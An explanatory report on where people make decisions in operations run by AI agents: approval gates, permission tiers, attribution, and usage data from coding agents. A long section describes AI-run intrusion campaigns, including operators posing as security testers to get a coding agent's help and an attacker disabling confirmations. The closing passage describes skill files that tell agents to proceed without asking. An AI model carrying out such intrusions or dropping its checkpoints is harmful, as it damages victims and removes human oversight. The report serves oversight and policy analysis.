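# Human decision points in operations run by AI agents, and what they mean for attribution and regulation

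## What is a human decision point in an operation run by AI?

A human decision point is any moment in an operation run by an AI agent when a person's choice determines what the agent does next. An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act over many steps, for example by running code, sending messages or moving money. People who use an agent leave most of the steps to it, but they still choose its goal and which files and accounts it can reach. In many systems, the agent must also stop at certain moments until a person lets it continue.

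These decision points matter most when something goes wrong. An agent may carry out hundreds of steps without a person directing any of them, so an investigator or a court has to look at the few choices that people did make. This applies both to a company whose agent pays the wrong supplier and to the group behind a 2025 espionage campaign in which agents carried out most of the intrusion.

### From a language model to an agent

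An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model can describe a bank transfer but cannot make one itself. To act, it produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives the details the tool needs. Other software then carries out the request. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

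Suppose a company sets up an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent has three tools: one opens an invoice, one looks up an order and one sends a payment. A run then goes like this:

1. The company's software sends the model its instructions, a description of the three tools and a notice that an invoice has arrived.
2. The model replies with a tool call, say "look up order" with the order number 4417.
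3. The software runs the lookup and sends the result back to the model, together with everything that went before.
4. The model produces its next tool call. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer instead of a call, refuses, or reaches a limit on length.

Programmers call the software around the model the harness. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) counts memory, login credentials, cost limits and approval gates as parts of it, and summarizes the arrangement as "the model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes". The environment is whatever the tools can affect, here a mailbox, an order database and a bank account.

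Ordinary payment software also moves money without a person at each step, but it follows a sequence that a programmer wrote beforehand, whereas an agent works out its sequence during the run. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes the difference as "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". If an invoice arrives without an order number, a conventional program rejects it or puts it in a queue, because someone wrote that rule. An agent might search the mailbox for a delivery note, infer the order from it and pay, without the manager who set the goal ever seeing those steps.

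### How the software makes an agent stop

A checkpoint is a decision point that the system's builders add on purpose, where the agent must stop until someone approves or refuses. It goes between a tool call and its execution, because the call does nothing until some software runs it.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how approval works in the company's toolkit for building agents. When the model makes a tool call that needs approval, the software records the call as pending and pauses the run without executing it. Someone approves or rejects the call, and the same run continues from where it paused. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* adds details that affect what evidence survives. The program can save the paused run to a file or database, so the answer may come long after the request. A person who rejects a call can send a message back to the model, such as "wrong supplier". A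 person can also give a standing approval, which covers every further call to the same tool for the rest of the run, including calls the model has not yet made.

Someone also has to write the rule that determines which calls stop. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a filter in three stages: the harness blocks forbidden actions, lets low-risk ones through, and sends whatever remains to a person. The sorting depends on whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage a mistake would do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that a programmer could write down almost as it stands. The agent should turn to a person if

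*p* < *τ*, or the action is irreversible, or *cost* > *B*

where *p* is the estimated chance of success, *τ* the lowest acceptable confidence and *B* the amount that the agent may spend on its own. Any one of the conditions is enough.

A pause does not prove that a person took part. OpenAI's toolkit lets "a person or policy" resolve the pause, and in some systems a second AI system allows or blocks each action, which is called automated approval. Some tools run without a pause in which the customer could intervene. Anthropic runs web searches on its own servers, and the search has usually finished before the customer's software receives anything. The customer can still leave the search tool switched off, but that is a permissions choice made before the run.

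Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent that files travel receipts, finds a hotel charge above the nightly cap, and asks whether it should fetch the company's expense policy. The traveller's answer is a human decision, but the pause is not a checkpoint, because nothing in the harness would have stopped the agent if the model hadn't asked.

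### Five places where a person can decide

The first human decision is the choice of a goal or, in an attack, a target. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of people working with the company's coding agent, separates planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). Choosing a goal is a planning decision, and one goal may cover many runs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the agency wrote with five American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, notes that designers give agents "triggers", conditions on which to act. If the trigger is the arrival of an email, an agent can start a run in June toward a goal that someone set in January.

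Setting an agent's permissions is a separate decision from setting its goal. Permissions determine which tools the agent can use and what it can reach, and people usually set them before the work starts. In some of its products, Anthropic lets users mark an action as always allowed, subject to approval, or blocked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, concludes that permission systems should separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. A scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate shows why. An organisation gives a software-update agent broad rights to change files. An insider outside the privileged IT group tells it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions, which someone else granted, cover the deletion.

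During the run, a person may have to approve something before it happens. A permission prompt covers a single action, such as one payment, and shows the approver the actual call. Plan approval covers a whole course of action before it begins. In the Plan Mode of Anthropic's coding agent, for example, the user sees the intended steps and can edit them before agreeing. The calls that follow may depart from the approved plan if the agent encounters something unexpected.

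A person can also interrupt an agent. The agent waits for approval at a checkpoint, but otherwise it carries on if nobody responds, so interruption works only if someone is watching at the right moment. Interruption also cannot reverse a payment that the bank has already made.

Finally, someone accepts or uses the result. For example, an engineer adds the agent's code to a product, an accountant relies on the agent's books, or a thief sells data that the agent copied. People often accept a result just by using it, without a separate approval step. Zhu and Cai argue that a check on the work should compare the state of the world with the goal, rather than rely on the model's own account of whether it succeeded.

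### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A common shorthand for these arrangements comes from the debate over military robots. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) divided robotic weapons into those that use force only on a human command (human in the loop), those that a person oversees and can override (human on the loop), and those that act without human input (human out of the loop). DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, still uses much the same scheme for military AI. With AI agents, a human is in the loop when the agent needs a person's approval for certain steps, and on the loop when the agent acts freely while a person watches and can stop it.

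The middle category is the hardest to define. Human Rights Watch classed some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited. The same doubt applies to an agent that has a stop button but nobody watching it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes a user in the role of observer, who can read activity logs and use an emergency off switch but can't intervene in any other way. This user is on the loop if they read the logs while the agent is still running, and otherwise out of it.

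The labels fit single steps better than whole operations. The invoice agent may open mail and look up orders overnight with nobody present. During office hours, a clerk may monitor its small payments and be able to stop them, while large payments wait for a signature. All three arrangements can occur in one operation on the same day, so a company that says its agent has "a human in the loop" has not said which steps the human controls.

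### The parties, and two meanings of attribution

The developer is the company that makes the AI model and usually sees the requests sent to it. The deployer is the organisation that uses an agent in its own business. The operator is the person or group who sets the agent to work and directs the operation, lawfully or not. An affected person bears the consequences but may have had no say in the operation, such as a supplier whose payment was sent to someone else or the victim of a break-in. These roles can overlap, as when a criminal who runs an agent on a rented server is both deployer and operator. A role can also be split between parties. Zhu and Cai distinguish the party that delegates a task from the person who handles approvals on its behalf, as a clerk does for a finance manager.

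No single party sees the whole operation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company cannot reliably group separate requests from a customer's software into a single session of work, or see human review that happens later in the customer's own systems. The developer may therefore have records of the tool calls but not of the approvals, which the deployer holds.

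Attribution can be technical or legal. Technical attribution is working out from evidence which person or group was behind an act. Legal attribution is treating an act, under a legal rule, as that of a person, company or state.

Another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate illustrates the technical problem. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs appear to show a trusted agent doing its job, so an investigator has to find out who was controlling the agent. The legal problem can remain even after every fact is known. Human Rights Watch considered whether the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot itself could be held responsible for a robot weapon's unlawful attack, and found none of these options satisfactory. Conversely, a rule may treat a payment as the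 company's act even if nobody ever learns which employee approved it.

### The five decisions in the invoice agent

Suppose that the company at first requires approval for every payment. Its people then make these choices:

| Decision | What the person does | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The finance manager tells the agent to pay every invoice that matches an order and a delivery | The instruction, with its date and the manager's account |
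| Permissions | An administrator lets the agent read invoices and orders and pay suppliers already on file, and blocks changes to bank details | The access settings and the history of changes to them |
| Approval | A clerk checks the supplier, sum, account and order, then approves or refuses | The pending call, its contents, the answer and the time |
| Interruption | The clerk notices two identical payments within a minute and stops the run | The stop command and the last completed call |
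| Acceptance | An accountant compares the month's payments with the bank statement and closes the books | The signed reconciliation |

Approval and interruption leave different gaps in the record. In OpenAI's sample code, the approver types "y" or "n", and the program stores the decision but not the approver's name. A company that wants to know which clerk approved a payment must add that itself. If nobody interrupts a run, the log looks the same whether a clerk watched carefully or was away.

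Now suppose the company requires approval only for payments above €5,000. This is a small change to the software, because OpenAI's toolkit accepts approval rules that depend on the contents of a call, and the call includes the amount. If the company receives 200 invoices a month, 188 averaging €900 and 12 averaging €15,000, the clerk makes 12 decisions instead of 200, and those 12 still cover slightly more than half of the money.

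Whoever set the limit made the human decision for the other 188 payments all at once, in advance and without seeing an invoice. If one of those payments turns out to be fraudulent, the file will contain the manager's instruction, the administrator's settings, the €5,000 rule and the agent's log, but no record of anyone looking at that payment before it went out. A human is on the loop for the small payments if a clerk watches them as they pass. If they go out at night, no human is involved until the accountant checks the bank statement.

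The limit also lets someone bypass the clerk by splitting a €9,800 bill into two bills of €4,900. Zhu and Cai point out more generally that individually permitted calls can add up to a prohibited outcome. The company could have the harness keep a running total for each supplier and stop the agent when the total passes €5,000. It could also adopt the full rule from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, but if the company counts bank transfers as irreversible, every payment goes back to the clerk. To keep the saving in time, someone has to decide that the company can bear losing a few thousand euros that it may never recover. That decision belongs among the permissions, and the settings history should show who made it and when.

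## Which decisions do attackers keep when AI agents run an intrusion?

In most intrusions that investigators have described in detail, people chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data. Between those decisions, some attackers approved each new stage, while others set a goal and came back for the results.

The fullest account of a single case is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, attributed it to the Chinese state and named the group behind it GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

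Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work (the hands-on steps of the attacks). In a shorter web version, Anthropic adds that people had to step in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". "Campaign" here seems to mean the attack on one target. If so, 30 targets would have required at most 120 to 180 human decisions, and probably far fewer, because most of the attacks failed before there was any data to take.

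### What people decided in the GTG-1002 campaign

Before the first attack, people wrote the software around Claude Code that split an attack into tasks, assigned them to agents and collected the results. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that this software was the hardest part of the system and took the most human labour.

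The operators chose the target. One of them entered the name of an organisation and, in Klein's description, clicked a button. The operators also posed to Claude as employees of security firms that were testing defences.

**From scouting to exploitation.** The AI mapped the targets' systems without guidance, several targets at a time, and reported what it had found. Klein says that Claude did not test for weaknesses until a person had reviewed these findings. Once the AI had found a weakness and prepared to use it, it wrote up its findings and an operator decided whether to go ahead. This was a plan approval, in which a single answer covered the break-in and the AI's first exploration of the network behind it, and nobody approved the individual commands.

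Anthropic gives two accounts of who decided to use stolen passwords and keys. In its overview, people authorized their use to move further into a network. In its description of that phase, the AI tested the credentials and moved between systems on its own, while people reviewed what it had collected and authorized access only to "particularly sensitive systems". The second account leaves much more to the AI, because most systems in a network are not particularly sensitive.

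**Which data to take.** The AI searched databases, sorted the contents by intelligence value and wrote a summary. An operator then approved the final selection. But in Anthropic's example, the AI had already downloaded the results and created an account to get back in before the operator saw the summary, so the operator's choice was more like accepting a result than approving an action. Anthropic's overview fits this reading, since it says the operator decided the scope of the theft and which data to keep.

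Anthropic also found signs that the group later used records the AI had kept throughout the intrusion to hand its access to other teams. Someone presumably decided on each handover, but Anthropic does not describe how.

The operators' messages at these points were short. Technology Magazine (2026) quotes examples Klein gave in an interview, including "Yes, continue", "Don't continue", and a message asking Claude whether it was sure. The refusals and the question suggest that the operators read at least some of the reports before answering. Anthropic has not published how often they refused, so it is hard to judge how much the approvals restrained the AI.

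### How large was the human share?

Anthropic gives working times for two parts of the campaign. The last column below shows people's share of the combined AI and human time, calculated by pairing the shorter times with each other and the longer times with each other.

| Example | AI work | Human work | Human share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using a weakness | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 3 to 4% |
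| Extracting data from a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 4 to 5% |

Other pairings widen the range. The share would be 14% in both examples if the slowest human review were paired with the fastest AI run, and about 1% if the fastest review were paired with the slowest run.

Most of this range lies below the 10 to 20% of "total effort" that Anthropic attributes to people, but the two figures probably measure different things. Under oath in December 2025, Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, described the 10 to 20% as the tasks in which operators reviewed Claude's output and directed the models (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). A review that takes only three minutes can still count as one task in ten.

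The two examples also leave out some human work, such as choosing targets. Anthropic based its estimate on the operation's tempo, request volume and activity patterns, which it observed through its own service, so it could not see what the operators did elsewhere. If the estimate included the weeks or months spent building the attack software, the human share of the effort would be higher, but nobody outside the group knows by how much.

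According to Graham, Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. By that measure, the operator was one worker in eleven, or 9%, close to the lower end of Anthropic's range. One person could manage this much because reviewing both stages for one target took between 7 and 30 minutes. Even at 30 minutes each, an operator could review 16 targets in an eight-hour day, if the AI's reports were accurate enough to need no further checking.

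### The dispute over Anthropic's account

Outside researchers could not check these figures. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that let other organisations look for the same intruder. He added that the attackers had used off-the-shelf techniques that existing defences detect. SC Media noted that disclosures of major incidents usually include such indicators, confirmation from a third party and statements from government agencies. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and received no answer (*Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*, 2025).

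Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but listed what the public still did not know. CyberScoop quotes her as asking "how often humans had to intervene" and how reliable the AI's output was. She also asked which tasks the AI had really accelerated and which ones ordinary hacking tools could have done just as well.

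Some researchers doubted that the AI could have done what Anthropic described. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why models should obey attackers 90% of the time when everyone else had to put up with flattery, refusals and nonsense. Ars Technica also suggested that the group might have done better with conventional methods and more people, since it succeeded against so few of its 30 targets.

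Anthropic only partly answered the complaint about indicators. Klein said the company had shared them with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to make them public. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security the same thing and named other AI labs among the recipients. Sharing the indicators lets recipients search their own systems, but it does not let anyone else check the 80 to 90% figure or the count of human decisions.

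Anthropic did correct one number in its web version, where it had first claimed that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The next day, it changed this to thousands of requests at the peak, "often multiple per second". Anthropic treats the speed as proof that people were not directing each step. Several requests per second is still too fast for a person typing instructions, so the correction doesn't undermine that argument. The speed does little to answer Easterly's last question, however, since ordinary automated tools are fast too.

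Evidence from other investigators has since made Tentler's doubt hard to maintain. Switzerland has confirmed five attacks that used AI agents, four of them successful (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). Dekel and Fakterman tracked other campaigns in which attackers automated intrusions with autonomous agents (*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, 2026). None of this work re-examines GTG-1002. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists the campaign, but its entry follows Anthropic's account and adds no evidence. It is reasonable to accept that agents did most of the work and that people approved a few major steps, but the exact percentages and the "4-6" figure remain estimates from Anthropic alone.

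### Where people stepped in during later operations

A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered a wider set of operations that the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of them, and Microsoft had independently described one of the methods in July. The cases show several ways of dividing the work between people and agents, but not how attackers typically use agents, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones.

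GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents ran much of the operation, including repairing tools that security products had detected. In the phishing work, the human operator mainly revised the written instructions that the agents reused across tasks, and so decided the method for many victims in advance. But Anthropic also places the group among those in which a person made each targeting decision.

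The same group used scheduled jobs to automatically renew stolen access and copy files from victims' cloud storage. Whoever set the schedule made the human decision for every later theft, as with the €5,000 limit in the invoice example.

GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, that targeted about 50 organisations. Thirteen of its agents collected public material on a schedule, and its search for software flaws continued while the operators were away. The operators developed the system and read its output. They also chose to take part themselves in entering a network, once the automated work or a weak password had opened a way in. They did this only against victims in China, although their agents were also working on targets abroad, and Anthropic does not explain why.

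The suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, left more to the AI. They gave it general goals, such as using a certain credential or retrieving data from a broad set of targets. The AI then examined the victim's systems, wrote and ran its own programs, reported back and repeated the process until it finished. The operators often did not understand the systems they were stealing from. In one case, agents did nearly all the work of copying login tokens from more than 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours. People became more involved again when it was time to make money from the data, by threatening to publish it or by selling it.

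Anthropic describes no approvals between the stages of these thefts. Attackers can therefore do without the sequence of approvals used in the GTG-1002 campaign, which was one group's way of working. Closer human control also did not make an operation less harmful. Anthropic reports that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step.

An extortion case from the summer of 2025 shows that attackers can stay closely involved and still leave important choices to the AI. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal it calls GTG-2002, who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, with ransom demands that sometimes exceeded $500,000. When Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign three months later, it contrasted that campaign with the extortion case, where it said people were still "very much in the loop".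 But the August report credits Claude with "both tactical and strategic decisions", including which data to take and how to word the demands.

An operator who intervenes often may decide less about the outcome than one who intervenes rarely. The extortionist directed the operation throughout and worked alongside Claude during live break-ins, but let Claude choose what to steal. GTG-1002's operators made that choice themselves, although they appeared only occasionally. A mock-up of the extortion case in the August report also includes a note that the attacker had disabled confirmations, which would have removed the permission prompts.

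### Why these decisions stay with people

Human operators have to check the AI's claims because some are false. During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Graham testified that this made operators spend more time validating results, and Anthropic called the problem an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

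But a person only has to check a claim if software cannot. Software can test a password by trying it. GTG-20006's agents kept revising their tools until security products stopped detecting them, and GTG-10007's agents tested their work on copies of the target products in a laboratory. In both cases an automatic test replaced a human reviewer. It is harder for software to test whether a stolen document is worth having. Unreliable output is therefore a better explanation for why people reviewed the AI's findings than for why they approved the move to a new stage. As models and tests improve, attackers will have less reason to have people check the AI's output.

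The risk of exposure is a more plausible reason to require human approval before a new stage. Breaking into a network is more likely to attract attention than scouting it from outside, and an intruder who misuses a stolen password on a closely watched system can lose the access already gained. Exposure does more damage to a spy who hopes to stay for months than to a thief who needs a day. GTG-1002's operators approved these steps. The ShinyHunters affiliates apparently did not, and in one case they went from first access to mass theft within hours. None of the operators has explained their reasons, so this explanation is inferred from which steps they approved.

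A case from November 2026 fits the same pattern. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports an operation with no human in the loop at any stage of the intrusion. Two months earlier, Google had not yet seen an attack of this kind, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. The automated tools worked fast but left conspicuous traces. The attackers seem to have accepted a higher chance of detection in return for speed, which a group that valued stealth might not have done.

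However, Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state group intent on hiding would have built its own system instead of using Claude, where an American company could watch it. She concluded that the group wanted to be seen. Her conclusion is hard to reconcile with Graham's testimony that the group went to great lengths to disguise its work, though her point about the choice of Claude still holds.

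Attackers can also automate part of the concealment. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes an intruder who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up agents that stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents changed network addresses without an operator, and their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own systems.

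The operators may also have kept these decisions only because they had not switched off the software's approval requests. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that "the models still requested approval" before exploitation and before using stolen credentials, which would fit this explanation if the requests came from Claude's own behavior or Claude Code's usual permission prompts. Anthropic's report refers instead to "authorization gates" in the attack process. If the group built those gates, the approvals reflect what its members wanted to control. The published evidence does not show where the requests came from.

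The choice of targets and the use of the results depend on what the attackers or their sponsor want. A model cannot infer from a victim's network whether an intelligence service would rather have drone designs or diplomats' letters, or whether a criminal would rather sell data or use it for blackmail. This explanation of why people keep these choices has the best support, because they kept them in very different kinds of operation. Anthropic concludes that humans have retained "the decisions that matter most to them", and it names target selection, making money from the findings and reviewing the results.

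Even so, a person can state an aim once and leave the AI to apply it. GTG-2002's operator wrote down how to rank targets, then let Claude select data and calculate ransoms. Someone also had to set up the fully automated attack that Google found, since its configuration file marked where the user should enter the access keys for the AI models. The stolen data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education, but Otto does not report whether a person picked those sites or the software came across them. If the software found them, the last human decision came before anyone knew who the victims would be.

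## Which decisions do people keep in ordinary work with agents?

In ordinary work, people keep much the same decisions as most attackers do. They choose the goal and judge the result, but they increasingly let the agent act without approving each action. Experienced users often switch off permission prompts and instead interrupt the agent when it goes wrong, and some products offer a second AI system that approves actions automatically. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where people adopted agents early and can test what an agent produces.

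### How often is a person involved?

The broadest data come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which used two sources. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. It covers thousands of customers but shows only one call at a time. The second was Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, but nearly all of that work is programming.

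In the API sample, 73% of the calls appeared to involve a human in some way. Agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, made 80% of the calls. Only about 8,000 calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

Claude assigned all of these labels because privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying data. When the company checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. The figures could still leave out later review in customers' own systems, which Anthropic cannot see.

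The 73% also covers more than approval. A person can be involved in a call without any power to stop it, for example because they wrote the message the agent is processing. Anthropic does not report how many of the calls someone approved.

The 0.8% figure is also easy to misread, because the sample consists of single calls and does not show how many runs include an irreversible step. If an agent reads 99 customer records and then sends one email in each run, only 1% of its calls are irreversible, but every run includes an irreversible action. Anthropic also could not separate real work from tests. For instance, some of the calls ordered cryptocurrency trades, and Anthropic does not know whether any took place.

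People were less involved in harder tasks. Claude found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic offers two explanations. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

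### From approving actions to interrupting them

The Claude Code data support the second explanation. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can choose to have every action approved automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did this in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did it in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they shift from approving each action beforehand to watching and stepping in when necessary.

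This is plausible, but the interruptions are too rare to show that people watch most of the time. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns. If interruptions were spread evenly, about 31% of experienced users' sessions would contain at least one, compared with 19% for new users. In the remaining sessions, the user may have watched closely and found nothing wrong, or may have been doing something else. Whether users watch probably depends partly on how long a turn lasts. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, which is short enough to sit through. But the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling back somewhat.

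People interrupt agents more often to correct their course than to prevent damage. In Anthropic's data, the most common reasons were to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) and to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, compared with 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The lower figure may mean that risky commands are rare, or that people seldom notice them in time.

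Agents also hand decisions back to people by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reasons for stopping were:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
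| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

In nearly half of these stops, Claude asked the user to choose an approach or clarify something, which gave the user a say in the plan. Claude asked for permission to act in only about one in nine. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

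Developers can influence how often their models ask questions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a guide for programmers, the model is more likely than its predecessors to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result. The guide warns that the model may therefore stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue, and it suggests instructions programmers can use to adjust this. So a company's programmers may have decided how many questions its employees see.

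### Who plans and who executes?

Anthropic's June 2026 study of coding sessions gives some evidence of who made the important choices, which counts of interruptions and approvals do not show. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

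This division resembles the one in the GTG-1002 campaign, where people chose the targets and the AI did most of the hands-on work. But in the coding sessions, Claude also made about 30% of the planning decisions, which include what approach to take and what counts as finished. So a user can set the goal and still leave the agent to decide when it has been met.

Each instruction from a user set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The average was about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. It was about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, so even the users who kept the most control did not dictate every action.

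Users whom the model rated as more expert in the task at hand gave fewer instructions per action and succeeded more often. Each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Novices' sessions ended in success confirmed by evidence such as passing tests 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind and value of work, so easier tasks are unlikely to explain the whole difference. However, the model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a user who writes precise instructions may look more expert partly because the session goes well.

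The study leaves out sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. The 70% figure therefore applies only to people who were taking part in the work.

People also exercise some control before the agent's first action. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it during the run and reviewing the result. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews can show that these practices exist, but not how common they are.

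### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Reviewing an agent's code does not replace approving its actions, because an agent can read a password file or delete a database without leaving any sign in the code it delivers. Wu and colleagues therefore asked developers separately how they review code and how they approve actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

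Quick approval may be sensible for a familiar, harmless command, and Wu and colleagues treat it as a habit rather than a mistake. But developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without looking closely, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards.

The autonomy an agent receives also seems to depend more on the person using it than on the work. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in the autonomy they reported, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, accounted for only 2%. Most of the remaining variation is unexplained. Still, two employees at the same company may supervise the same kind of task very differently unless the company sets a common rule.

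Only 20% of the developers reported logging or auditing what their agents did. If an action later causes harm, many of the others may have the finished code but no record of what the agent did or who approved it.

These results come from developers' own accounts of their habits. Wu and colleagues also discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 responses, mostly because people had answered too quickly. The main results held both for respondents recruited through social media and referrals and for those recruited through a paid survey platform.

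### Where products place their checkpoints

Products differ in which actions require a person's involvement and in who sets that rule. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* and later *o3 CUA System Card* describe three tiers of safeguards in Operator, the company's early browser agent. Operator asked the user to confirm before it completed a transaction. On high-risk websites such as email, it required the user to supervise actively in "Watch Mode". It refused the riskiest tasks, a decision OpenAI made once for all users.

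OpenAI's current coding agent, Codex, gives more of these choices to the customer. It normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area with limits on files and network access. Under the three common settings, Codex asks before any command outside a trusted set, asks only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never asks. The user answers these requests by default, but since April 2026 the customer can have a separate reviewer agent approve or deny eligible ones, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*.

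OpenAI uses this option itself. *Running Codex safely* describes how the company lets its own Codex agents reach known websites freely but requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The published settings send eligible requests to the reviewer agent, so the approval need not come from a person. When Codex operates other programs on a computer, however, requests to use an application still go directly to the user.

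Administrators can now also configure the confirmation step. Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision* lists controls for GPT-6 Astra, which can operate websites and desktop programs. These controls cover approved sites and applications, uploads and downloads, and the actions that a person must confirm. Whether an employee sees a confirmation request may therefore depend on a choice that someone in the IT department made earlier.

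AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, built two kinds of checkpoint into an earlier product, Bedrock Agents. The first, user confirmation, is a permission prompt, which AWS illustrates with an agent that helps employees request time off. With the second, return of control, the agent passes the whole call to the customer's application. AWS says the application can show the call to a user, change its details, check it automatically or reject it. Return of control therefore creates a human decision only if the customer's programmers choose to involve someone.

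Bedrock Agents has been closed to new customers since July 30, 2026, according to Barking Iguana, a personal website. In guidance for its newer product, AgentCore, AWS recommends sorting actions into three tiers:

| Tier | Actions | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low-risk and reversible | None during the run |
| Notify | Medium-risk | A person learns of the action, but it goes ahead |
| Approve | High-risk or irreversible | A person must approve first |

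A human is in the loop only for the last tier. In the middle tier, a human is on the loop if the notice arrives in time to stop the action. AWS advises customers to enforce the tiers in software outside the agent, so the model cannot skip a checkpoint by ignoring an instruction. The person who sorts actions into tiers then has more influence than the person who answers approval requests, because an action wrongly placed in an earlier tier never triggers a request.

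### Instructions that tell agents not to ask

Checkpoints that depend on written instructions are easier to remove. Many agents load skills, which are files of reusable instructions for a particular kind of task, such as publishing a new version of a program. People copy these files from one another, and a file can include a one-line instruction to proceed without asking.

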